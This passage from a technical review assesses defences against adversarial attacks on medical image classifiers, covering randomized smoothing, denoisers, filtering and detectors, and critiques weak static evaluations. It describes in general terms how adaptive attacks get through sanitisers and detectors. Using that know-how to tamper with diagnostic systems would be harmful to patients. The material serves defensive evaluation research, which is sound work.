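Diffusion models usually scale intensities to between −1 and 1, so a noise level of $\sigma=0.5$ on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1, and the matching $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. The system multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, denoises it and classifies the result.

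Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step, whereas a purifier such as DiffPure uses many. A single step produces a blurrier image but more accurate classification. They suggest that the first step already uses all the information in the noisy image, and that each further step adds fresh noise and requires the denoiser to fill in missing detail. For a scan, using one step also reduces the opportunity for the denoiser to add plausible tissue that isn't there.

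| Certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) | – | – |
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

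Each column uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so a row doesn't describe a single system. A hospital has to choose $\sigma$ before an attack arrives, so it can't get both the 71.1% at radius 0.5 and the 29.5% at radius 2.0. The diffusion denoiser also loses its advantage as the noise grows. At a radius of 3.0, the best specially trained model reached 23.4%.

The denoiser accounts for only part of the improvement at 0.5. Carlini and colleagues also used a classifier with 305 million parameters that scores 88.6% on clean images, and their off-the-shelf models had learned from extra data that the earlier methods in their comparison did not use. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each colour value by a third of a grey level, and the 3.0 column corresponds to a change of about two grey levels.

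Another option is to retrain part of the classifier. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of weights, to make a pretrained model cope with noise. Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier on denoised images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%.

Progress since then has been modest. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes a version whose many denoising steps adapt to the image, but still describes smoothing as able to certify only against small attacks and as reducing clean accuracy. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, put noise inside the network and limit how much each block can amplify a change to its input. They report 55.6%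 certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. This is well below the 2022 figure, though Carlini and colleagues used a much larger classifier.

Dhar and colleagues' figures also need checking. They calculate the radius assuming that the whole network amplifies a change at most twofold. But their proof establishes that limit only for each block, and the limits multiply across successive blocks, so ten blocks could amplify a change 1,024-fold. Their comparison table lists Cohen and colleagues' method at 0% certified accuracy for a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, but the original result was 49%. It also lists a certified radius of 1.5 at $\sigma=0.25$ for another method that votes over Gaussian noise. That radius is six times the noise level, and certifying it would take billions of unanimous votes.

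### Lost accuracy and shrinking classes

Noise hides detail from the classifier, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) proved in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that beyond a certain noise level, a model trained on noisy images can no longer reproduce every labelling of the training set that it could reproduce without the noise. A task the model could have learned perfectly may then have no perfect solution. However, a model that can reproduce fewer labellings is also less prone to memorise its training set, so its accuracy on new images is closer to its accuracy on the training images.

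The loss in accuracy varies by class. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured accuracy for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using classifiers trained with matching noise. At $\sigma=0.12$ the smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At $\sigma=1.00$ it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

| CIFAR-10 results from Mohapatra and colleagues | σ = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
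|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 68% | 55% | 42% | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the best class | 93% | 89% | 82% | 73% | 53% | 41% |
| Mean radius, correct answers only | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Mean radius, errors counted as 0 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

When errors count as zero, the mean certified radius peaks at around $\sigma=0.5$ and then falls as more noise is added. The radii of correct answers alone keep growing, so looking only at them would lead to the wrong conclusion that more noise is always better.

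Smoothing harms some classes more than others because of the geometry of high-dimensional noise. Suppose $f$ assigns one class to all images within a distance of 10 from a typical example, and another class to everything else. Noise on a 224 × 224 greyscale image has a length of about $224\sigma$. Once $\sigma$ exceeds 10/224, or about 0.045, more than half of the noisy copies of even that example land outside the region, and the smoothed classifier never returns the first class. Real class regions aren't balls, but any class that occupies a compact region surrounded by another is at risk. This could easily include a rare disease whose images all look like slight variations on normal anatomy.

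Noise training doesn't always help. It trains $f$ to classify individual noisy copies correctly, and Mohapatra and colleagues show that this is a different goal from getting the vote right for every class. They constructed simple datasets on which a classifier trained and smoothed with the same noise gets nearly all of one class right and nearly all of another wrong. With data scaled from 0 to 1, this happened at a $\sigma$ of about 0.7, which is within the range researchers use.

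Smoothing only some images can limit the loss of accuracy. Kumari and colleagues describe ACES, which uses a learned selector to send each image either to the smoothed classifier or to an accurate but fragile one. The defender has to smooth the selector too, since an attacker could otherwise steer an image to the fragile model.

### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, built an example in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial image exists at a distance of 0.8. They used the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

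The proof relies on the noise distributions around two nearby images overlapping so much that no classifier can reliably tell which image a noisy copy came from. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value of 0.500 or 0.503, it rounds the sum, and the last digits of the result can depend on the starting value. A base classifier built to read those digits can identify the original image despite the noise.

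This mostly matters if the defender can't trust the model's supplier, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce a classifier that reads the last digits. Voráček and Hein's repair takes almost no extra time for images with whole-number intensities, and on the classifiers they tested it gave nearly the same certificates as the faulty procedure, so there is little reason to leave it out of a medical system.

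Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found rounding errors in other types of certificate. They searched for images just inside the certified radius that changed the prediction, and succeeded on more than half of their random linear classifiers and on up to 15% of the images they tried against a neural network with a conventional verifier. In theory, both rates should have been zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't a reliable fix, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model, and some attacks still worked after a reduction of 0.1. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the range that must contain each true value.

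### The cost of sampling

At 110 seconds per image, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Newer hardware is faster, but classifiers have also grown. Carlini and colleagues report that one pass through their denoiser and classifier takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre chip. If each noisy copy takes that long, the 10,000 copies they used for one certificate would take about four hours.

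*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of noisy copies: stopping once the estimate of the radius has settled, using fewer copies for easy images, or reusing results from a related classifier. Compressing the network is riskier. Kumari and colleagues note that pruning it or storing its weights less precisely produces a different model, so the old certificates may no longer hold.

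*RRISE* avoids sampling when the system is in use. Park and colleagues classify noisy copies of the training images in advance, record the vote shares, and train a second network to predict those shares from the clean image. They then measure how far the predictions tend to exceed the true shares on a separate set of images, and subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. If the network predicts a share of 0.93 and the margin is 0.03, the corrected share is 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.64 at $\sigma=0.5$. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary sampling with up to 10,000 copies per image. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved more computation than the preparation used.

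The safety margin from *RRISE* is reliable for new images from the same source as the calibration images, but not for images that an attacker has altered. Ordinary smoothing runs the vote on whatever image arrives, attacked or not. *RRISE* instead feeds the arriving image straight into an unsmoothed network, so an attacker can look for a perturbation that makes this network predict a wrong class with a large vote share. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which is not run at that point. The method therefore looks better suited to auditing a model on trusted scans than to screening scans that may have been tampered with.

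### Attacks from outside the radius

An attacker doesn't have to stay inside the certified ball. Brightening a 224 × 224 scan by eight grey levels is a perturbation of length 7.0, and turning a 20 × 20 patch from black to white is one of length 20. Shifting the whole image by a pixel can easily exceed a radius of 0.64 if the image has sharp edges. A clinician would regard the shift as harmless and might not notice the brightening, but the certificate covers neither. Researchers have extended smoothing to some transformations, such as rotations, by randomising the transformation itself, but each certificate covers only the transformations it was designed for.

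The certificate also applies to the image the classifier receives, which may differ from the one the scanner produced. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64, no perturbation smaller than that can have changed the smoothed classifier's answer. With a larger perturbation, an attacker can move a scan deep into the region of the wrong class. The procedure will then certify the wrong answer, perhaps with a larger radius than the original scan would have had, so a large radius does not show that the image is free of tampering.

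### Stable and wrong

The theorem guarantees that the prediction stays constant near the image, but that prediction can be wrong. A model that labels every chest X-ray healthy gives the same label to all noisy copies of a scan, so every scan gets the maximum radius of 3.8σ. If 95% of the patients in the test set are healthy, the model's certified accuracy is 95% at every radius up to that maximum, even though it misses every case of disease. In use, a clinic can't tell from the radius on a patient's report whether the diagnosis is correct, and it can't compute certified accuracy because it doesn't yet have the true label.

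For small lesions, a large certified radius can be evidence of a mistake. In a 224 × 224 mammogram, the only sign of cancer might be four single-pixel microcalcifications, each 80 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing all four takes a perturbation of length 0.63. A certified radius of 0.64 would therefore prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer with and without them, so one of the answers must be wrong. If the classifier gets both images right, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two radii can add up to at most 0.63. Konz and Mazurowski's finding that radiological images with different labels can look very alike suggests that such pairs are common in medicine. For these patients, better noise, denoisers or sampling cannot raise the radii past the limit set by the distance between the two images without making the diagnosis less accurate.

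## Sanitisers and noise voting tested on medical image classifiers

Most tests of sanitisers on medical images have used static attacks, so their results are upper bounds, which an informed attacker might lower a great deal. Such tests are also few relative to the amount of research on medical robustness. Dong and colleagues list about 70 papers on medical defences from 2018 to 2024, of which nine process the image before it reaches the model. Seven of those nine deal with classification, covering chest X-rays, CT scans, skin images and retinal photographs, but not pathology slides, MRI or ultrasound.

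### A vote over noisy, filtered copies

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) combines filtering with a noise vote. It makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, filters them and runs an already trained classifier on the results. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis. The classifier doesn't need retraining, so a hospital could add MedRDF to a product it had bought.

The design resembles denoised smoothing with a simple filter in place of the trained denoiser, but it has no certified radius. With Gaussian noise ($\sigma=0.1$ and 10,000 copies), a certified radius could be at most 0.32, while covering a change of 8/255 in every pixel of an X-ray would require 7.0.

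Xu and colleagues used a public collection of 3,886 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, viral pneumonia or neither, and kept a tenth for testing. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

| ResNet-18 accuracy on chest X-rays | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
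| Median filter, no vote | 94.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vote, Gaussian noise, no filter | 28.8% | 30.8% | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| Vote, Gaussian noise, median filter | 94.2% | 89.4% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| Vote, salt-and-pepper noise, blurring | 95.6% | 82.2% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Vote, salt-and-pepper noise, median filter | 91.2% | 93.2% | 89.6% | 90.4% |

The defence needs both the median filter and the noise vote. With the filter alone, accuracy under 100-step PGD is zero. Voting over unfiltered Gaussian noise does worse than random guessing among three classes, even on clean images, because ResNet-18 was never trained on noisy X-rays. The filter and vote together reach 89.6% accuracy under PGD but lower clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

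The noise probably helps by making the filter less predictable. In the 3 × 3 checkerboard patch described earlier, with five pixels at 104 and four at 96, the median is 104. If the noise turns one of the 104s black, the median becomes 96. Across thousands of copies, these random switches break up the attacker's pattern, while large structures such as ribs and lungs stay the same.

The vote takes little time to compute. A diagnosis took 3.8 seconds per X-ray with 10,000 noisy copies and 0.1 seconds with 100, and using the smaller number lowered accuracy under seven-step PGD by only one point.

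The other dataset was DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. The same combination of salt-and-pepper noise and median filter lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 74.1% to 69.0% and raised its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 0.0% to 64.1%. The images had been shrunk from 600 × 450 pixels to 28 × 28 before the experiment began, so each pixel stands for about 340 original ones and most fine detail was already gone.

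Xu and colleagues reject resizing and compression because they can erase small lesions. The same objection applies to their own median filter, which removes isolated bright pixels such as microcalcifications. The experiments on the two datasets do not test for this loss of detail.

MedRDF also gives the doctor a measure of confidence in each diagnosis. It multiplies the gap between the two largest vote shares by the number of classes, and Xu and colleagues suggest rechecking the diagnosis when the result is below 1 in a three-class task. On clean X-rays with ResNet-50, this rule flagged 7.8% of images, and the system had misdiagnosed 92% of those. Among the images it didn't flag, 98.5% of diagnoses were correct. A clinic might find the rule useful even without attacks. But an attacker could target the vote gap as well as the diagnosis, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did with smoothed confidence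 scores.

### Accuracy that rises with the attack budget

Before choosing a noise level, Xu and colleagues tried several with ResNet-50, using salt-and-pepper noise and the median filter against 100-step PGD.

| MedRDF accuracy on chest X-rays | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.4% | 91.6% | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| 2/255 | 93.0% | 91.8% | 79.4% | 51.6% |
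| 4/255 | 92.4% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 84.8% | 59.6% |
| 16/255 | 87.8% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 73.0% |

At a noise level of 0.2, accuracy rises from 50.0% to 73.0% as the attack gets stronger, which is a warning sign of a failed attack. An attacker could have held accuracy at 50.0% by leaving the images unchanged, so the reported 73.0% is at least 23 points too high.

This happened because Xu and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-50 alone, without the noise, filter and vote. The resulting perturbations reliably mislead the undefended network but won't necessarily mislead the full system. They may even help it classify images under heavy noise, because PGD uses the correct label to compute them and so leaves some information about that label in the image.

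At 0.1, the level Xu and colleagues chose, accuracy stays near 91% whatever the attack budget, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it comes from the same static attack. The problem is clearer on the skin images, where seven-step PGD raised MedRDF's accuracy with ResNet-50 from 68.7% to 78.5%, above the undefended network's 73.0% on clean images. On the X-rays with ResNet-18, a single-step attack reduced accuracy more than 100 steps of PGD did, to 84.6% compared with 89.6%.

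Xu and colleagues also ran two query-based attacks, SPSA and RayS, which would have adapted to the defence automatically if they had queried the whole system. The results suggest that the attacks queried only the network without the defence. The vote over unfiltered Gaussian noise had 28.8% accuracy on clean X-rays but 64.6% under RayS. An attacker querying that system would have found most images already misdiagnosed and left them unchanged, so accuracy could not have risen. The 86 to 87% accuracy of MedRDF's better versions under these attacks is therefore probably weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who can query the deployed system.

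An adaptive test would take little compute. Salt-and-pepper noise either replaces a pixel or leaves it alone, and a median filter copies one pixel from its window, so useful gradients pass through both. The attacker could run PGD through them and average over many draws of noise (the EOT method). With 100 steps and 100 noisy copies per step, this takes 10,000 forward and backward passes, about three times the work of one MedRDF diagnosis. Xu and colleagues do not describe such a test.

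The MedRDF paper's comparison with adversarial training is hard to accept because the attack on MedRDF targeted only the bare network. Under 100-step PGD, the paper reports 65.0% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, 74.6% for a later variant called MART, and 89.6% for MedRDF. An adversarially trained network has no separate sanitiser, so an ordinary white-box attack on it targets the whole defence.

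The comparison also understates how much clean accuracy MedRDF loses. It lists MedRDF's clean accuracy as 95.6%, but that figure belongs to the version with blurring, which scored 54.0% under 100-step PGD. The version that scored 89.6% had a clean accuracy of 91.2%, below both adversarially trained networks (95.2% and 94.0%).

### Learned denoisers and autoencoders

In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested Liao and colleagues' denoiser on chest X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or no disease. They trained a VGG-19 network and attacked it with FGSM and PGD at random strengths between 0.8 and 8, apparently measured in grey levels. Either attack reduced its accuracy from 91% to 8%. They also tested the attacked images on COVID-Net, a separate model for the same task, whose accuracy fell from 87% to 64% under FGSM and to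 67% under PGD.

They then trained denoisers on the attacked images, using VGG-19 to guide the training. One denoiser learned to match the clean pixels, one to reproduce VGG-19's raw class scores for the clean image, and one to do both.

| Accuracy on attacked X-rays | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 8% | 64% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 8% | 64% |
| Denoiser trained on class scores | 82% | 33% |
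| Denoiser trained on both | 76% | 38% |

The denoiser that restored VGG-19's performance harmed COVID-Net far more than the attacks alone did. With it, COVID-Net's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.00 for COVID-19 and pneumonia and 0.50 for healthy patients. If the three classes are equally common, these scores match those of a system that labels every X-ray normal and so misses every patient with either disease.

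Kansal and colleagues explain that the denoiser had become dependent on VGG-19, the model it trained with. In effect, it had learned to add a perturbation that moved VGG-19's scores in the right direction, which did not require restoring the X-ray. Its output was visibly different from the original.

This is a serious obstacle for a hospital that can't see inside its classifier, because it would have to train the denoiser on a substitute classifier. Substitutes worked much better in Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing. Their denoisers only had to remove random noise of a known strength, which doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas Kansal and colleagues' denoiser had to remove perturbations computed against one particular network.

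Even the 82% comes from a static test, in which the attacker knew VGG-19 but not the denoiser. Kansal and colleagues call this setting "white box", by which they mean that the denoiser was trained with the model it protects. They also give no accuracy for clean images after denoising, so the effect on ordinary patients is unknown.

Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, trained an autoencoder to reproduce 3,000 clean chest X-rays, without using the classifier or any adversarial images. The X-rays were of children aged one to five with bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or no disease. The three classifiers were between 82.6% and 86% accurate on clean images. The attacks, again static, were FGSM and PGD at five strengths from 0.001 to 0.4. The strongest changes pixels by up to 102 grey levels.

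PGD cut the VGG-16 network's accuracy from 86% to as low as 19%. The autoencoder improved accuracy under PGD by at most 16 points. If that gain applied to the worst attack, accuracy would have reached 35%, just above the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes.

The autoencoder's design may explain the modest gain. It shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 but keeps 32 values at each position, so its code contains 100,352 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels. The code's size therefore doesn't prevent it from storing a perturbation. The reconstructions were also rough, with an average squared error of 0.0173 on validation images. On a scale from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical error of about 34 grey levels per pixel, many times larger than the perturbation at the two weakest settings.

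In *Improving robustness of medical image diagnosis with denoising convolutional neural networks*, Xue and colleagues (2019) built an autoencoder into the classifier, whereas the previous two teams used a separate denoiser. They trained the network to keep its internal features stable under general noise. In their literature review, Ashraf and colleagues give its best accuracy as 70.92% on X-rays and skin images attacked with FGSM, iterated FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. Ashraf and colleagues don't say whether the attacker's gradients passed through the autoencoder. In a white-box attack on the whole network they normally would, which would make 70.92% stronger evidence than a similar figure for a separate denoiser. A practical drawback of the design is that the developer has to retrain the model.

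The same review describes *Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation* (2020), which replaces each pixel value with an interval, much as bit-depth reduction does, and trains the classifier on the result. It reportedly kept accuracy above 96% on COVID-19 X-rays and CT scans under six attacks and lost no more than two points. Those figures are better than almost any others in medical imaging. However, all six attacks (Carlini–Wagner and five from the FGSM, PGD and DeepFool families) follow gradients, and sorting pixels into intervals leaves no useful gradient. Without an attack that uses BPDA to get past the intervals, gradient masking could account for much of the result.

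### Blurring and compression on chest X-rays

Two studies from 2026 tested the simplest sanitisers and found little benefit. Their attacks were also static, but in this case that strengthens the conclusion, because an attacker who knows about a filter can do at least as much damage as one who doesn't. A filter that fails a static test therefore doesn't need further testing.

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tested an X-ray classifier with primary health centres in Nigeria in mind. They fine-tuned the DenseNet121 neural network on 600 chest X-rays and tested it on 150 others, 50 each for COVID-19, other pneumonia and no disease. They used a one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021, or about five grey levels.

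| DenseNet121 accuracy on 150 X-rays | |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.3% |
| Attacked, no defence | 61.3% |
| Attacked, then blurred | 34.7% |
| Attacked, vote over five shifted or flipped copies | 72.7% |

Blurring reduced the number of correct answers to 52 out of 150, when guessing would give about 50. Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that blurring destroyed the fine texture the network relies on and left the adversarial signal in place.

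Their experiment can't separate those two effects because they didn't report accuracy on blurred clean images. If that were also about 35%, blurring alone would explain the result. Blurring doesn't always lower accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 had the same 94.4% accuracy on COVID-19 X-rays with or without a Gaussian filter, though that filter may have differed in strength.

A processing error could also explain such a severe drop. Gabriel and Yusuf used a function from the SciPy software library that by default blurs along every dimension of its input. If it were given a stack of X-rays, it would mix neighbouring patients' images. They don't describe how they applied it, but their code is public, so another team could check this and run the missing test on clean images.

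Voting over shifted and flipped copies gave 17 more correct answers than no defence. This is promising for such a simple method, but the test used a one-step attack, which is much weaker than PGD. The vote also uses only five copies and small shifts, so an informed attacker would have little randomness to average over. Gabriel and Yusuf also tested adversarial fine-tuning for just five training steps. They describe it as a failure but don't report its accuracy.

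Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, compared blurring and JPEG compression with adversarial training. They tested FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and their own attack, which sets no limit on how much the pixels can change. Their attack gives a diffusion model the original X-ray and a short text prompt containing an invented word, then adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the redrawn X-ray misleads the classifier. Because the diffusion model redraws the whole image, the change looks like ordinary variation between X-rays and leaves no fine noise for a filter to remove.

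The table gives AUC for EfficientNet, a network that looks for 15 chest diseases at once. Its AUC on clean images was 0.799.

| AUC in Pal and colleagues' static tests | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Blurring | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
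| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Blurring raised AUC by at most 0.016 and JPEG compression by at most 0.037. Against the diffusion attack, JPEG recovered about 6% of the lost AUC, compared with 26% for the stronger adversarial training. None of these results would be good enough for clinical use, since the best AUC, 0.599, is much closer to chance than to the AUC on clean images.

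Adversarial training might do better than this in a fuller test. Pal and colleagues added a set of attacked images to the training data and retrained once, whereas Mądry and colleagues recompute the attack at every training step. But Pal and colleagues don't say whether they generated new attacks against the retrained network. If they reused the old ones, the figures for adversarial training also come from a static test, and its advantage over filtering may be smaller than it appears.

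Their conventional attacks don't seem very strong either. In three of the six combinations of network and task, PGD did less damage than one-step FGSM, which suggests PGD was poorly tuned. Blurring and JPEG compression barely helped even against these attacks.

The diffusion results need some care because redrawing an X-ray can change what it shows. Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to compare the original and altered images. The clinician's reading stayed the same in 95.9% of cases for a single disease (partial lung collapse), but in only 73.8% for the 15-disease task shown in the table. In the remaining cases, the altered X-ray may show something different, so a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily wrong, and a sanitiser shouldn't be expected to restore the original diagnosis.

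Filtering alone gave little or no protection in all three sets of X-ray experiments. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 stayed at 0.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD after either blurring or median filtering. Pal and colleagues found almost no gain, and Gabriel and Yusuf found a loss. Simple filters also performed poorly on everyday photographs against BIM, an attack similar to PGD.

### A hybrid defence tested on poisoned images

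In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) combined adversarial training with JPEG compression, median filtering and denoising inside the network. They used ResNet-50 and five classes from a collection of more than 33,000 skin photographs. They report that the combination blocked 72% of adversarial inputs, while adversarial training alone cut attack success by 58%.

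The attack doesn't match the defence, so those figures are weak evidence that the filters help. Gerhart and Iyangar describe using Nightshade, a tool that alters training images so that a model learns the wrong associations. After training, the damage is in the model's weights, and filtering a new patient's untampered photograph can't undo it. They also discuss attacks on finished models in general terms and mention FGSM and PGD as sources of training examples, but they give no perturbation budget and don't explain which attack the 72% refers to.

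It is also unclear how much clean accuracy the hybrid loses. Gerhart and Iyangar write that it preserved 89% of the model's original clean accuracy, "just a 3% drop", but keeping 89% of the original would be an 11% loss. The numbers fit if clean accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, though they don't state that. The 72% therefore can't count as evidence about either static or adaptive attacks on a scan.

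### Medical Aegis and attacks through the defence

Yao, He and Zhou (2021) attacked their own defence in *Medical Aegis*. The defence first applies JPEG compression at quality 80 to weaken the perturbation, then uses a detector to check the classifier's internal features and reject the image if they look abnormal. Yao and colleagues adversarially trained a separate detector for each diagnosis, against PGD attacks designed to pass off an image from one class as a normal member of another.

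The detector is based on the idea that an attacker has less control over a network's early layers than its late ones. To measure this, Yao and colleagues used attacks with a budget of 4/256 to maximise the average activity of each layer in ResNet-50. On retinal photographs, the attacks raised the first layer's activity by 7% and the second-to-last layer's by 481%. An attacker who makes the late layers look normal may therefore still leave traces in the early ones.

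JPEG compression reduced the attacker's control further, even though the attack used BPDA to work through it. The rise in the second-to-last layer was 199% at quality 90 and 54% at quality 70. Some of that reduction may come from errors in BPDA's approximate gradients instead of from JPEG itself. A 54% rise could still be enough to change a diagnosis, which would explain why JPEG alone protects photographs so poorly against adaptive attacks.

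For the full tests, Yao and colleagues used 3,663 retinal photographs, with or without diabetic eye disease, and 5,863 chest X-rays, with or without pneumonia. The perturbation budget was 16/256, and the adaptive attacks ran for 100 steps from a random start. One imitated the internal features of a single normal image. Another, the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC), pushed the features at every layer towards those typical of the target class. The most direct attack used full access to the detector to try to fool both it and the classifier, and a variant reduced the step size halfway through.

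The detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. With JPEG, the AUC stayed at 0.987 or above under every adaptive attack, on both datasets and with both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Without JPEG, it fell as low as 0.902. Yao and colleagues call Medical Aegis the first successful defence against strong adaptive attacks on medical images.

JPEG compression barely changed VGG-16's AUC for diagnosis, which was 0.997 on uncompressed images and 0.996 at the chosen quality. Dropping the last four bits of each pixel lowered it to 0.968, so coarse rounding did more harm than JPEG.

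One result suggests that the adaptive attacks could have been stronger. On retinal photographs with ResNet-50, a Carlini–Wagner attack that ignored the detector reduced the AUC to 0.923, while the attacks designed to fool the detector never reduced it below 0.987. An attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it, so the better-informed attack should never do worse if the budgets are comparable. Carlini–Wagner perturbations are small and would probably fit within 16/256. Adding JPEG also made this attack harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.977 to 0.923. Yao and colleagues noticed this drop and guess that their detector may have overfitted to adaptive attacks.

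A stronger test would use many more steps, several restarts and the version of JPEG with smooth rounding, which gives better gradients than a crude substitute. It could also separate the attacker's two goals, because Yao and colleagues added the classifier's loss to the detector's score, and that sum can improve while one goal remains unmet. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed their developers' own adaptive tests, so an outside team needs to confirm the near-perfect scores.

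Unlike MedRDF or a denoiser, Medical Aegis rejects the perturbed scans it detects and gives no diagnosis for them. An attacker who only wants to delay a patient's result can therefore succeed by triggering the detector. Yao and colleagues report the detection rate at a threshold that rejects 10% of clean images, which would be far too many for a busy clinic. A detector with an AUC close to 1 could use a threshold that rejects far fewer, but they give no results for one.

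### Static and adaptive results compared

Studies of detection provide the clearest medical evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. Ma and colleagues' detectors had AUCs above 0.98 against static attacks on medical images. Their methods included kernel density, which measures how close an image's internal features are to those of known clean images, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how the features spread out around it. Yao and colleagues tested these two methods and two others on retinal photographs against PGD combined with HFC.

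| Detector AUC under PGD with HFC, retinal photographs | Without JPEG | With JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.575 | 0.759 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.052 | 0.820 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.828 | 0.880 |
| Neural-network detector | 0.588 | 0.719 |
| Medical Aegis's detector | 0.992 | 1.000 |

The kernel density detector went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its class, did much worse than guessing because the attack had made perturbed images look more typical than genuine ones. The two teams used different budgets and implementations, so the size of the drop is approximate, but performance clearly fell.

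Without JPEG, Medical Aegis's own detector shows the same effect to a lesser degree. With ResNet-50 on retinal photographs, its AUC was 0.992 against ordinary PGD and 0.906 against the attack with full access. The chance of rating a clean image as more suspicious than an attacked one therefore rose from 0.8% to 9.4%.

The studies that report diagnostic accuracy offer no such pair of results. Xu, Kansal, Pal and their colleagues, and Gabriel and Yusuf, all computed their attacks without the sanitiser. The nearest comparison is for random resizing and padding, which Xu and colleagues also tested on chest X-rays. With ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, this defence had 54.8% accuracy under static 100-step PGD and only 66.2% on clean images. Athalye and colleagues' adaptive attack, with nearly the same budget, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% on everyday photographs. MedRDF also depends on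 randomness, so its 89.6% could fall a long way under an adaptive attack.

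## Certified smoothing in medical classification, segmentation and reconstruction

A certified radius holds whatever the attacker knows, so it avoids the doubts raised by MedRDF's static tests. The kind of certificate available depends on the model's output. For a classifier, the certificate guarantees that one label won't change. A segmentation model returns a mask that labels every pixel, for example as lung, heart or background, so each pixel needs its own vote. A reconstruction model turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image, so there are no labels to count. The defender can only average the outputs and try to limit how far the average moves.

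### Learning prompts instead of retraining

Medical vision-language models learn from images paired with text. To classify an X-ray, a developer writes one sentence per diagnosis, such as "an X-ray image of a pneumonia patient". A text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, an image encoder does the same for the X-ray, and the model picks the sentence whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

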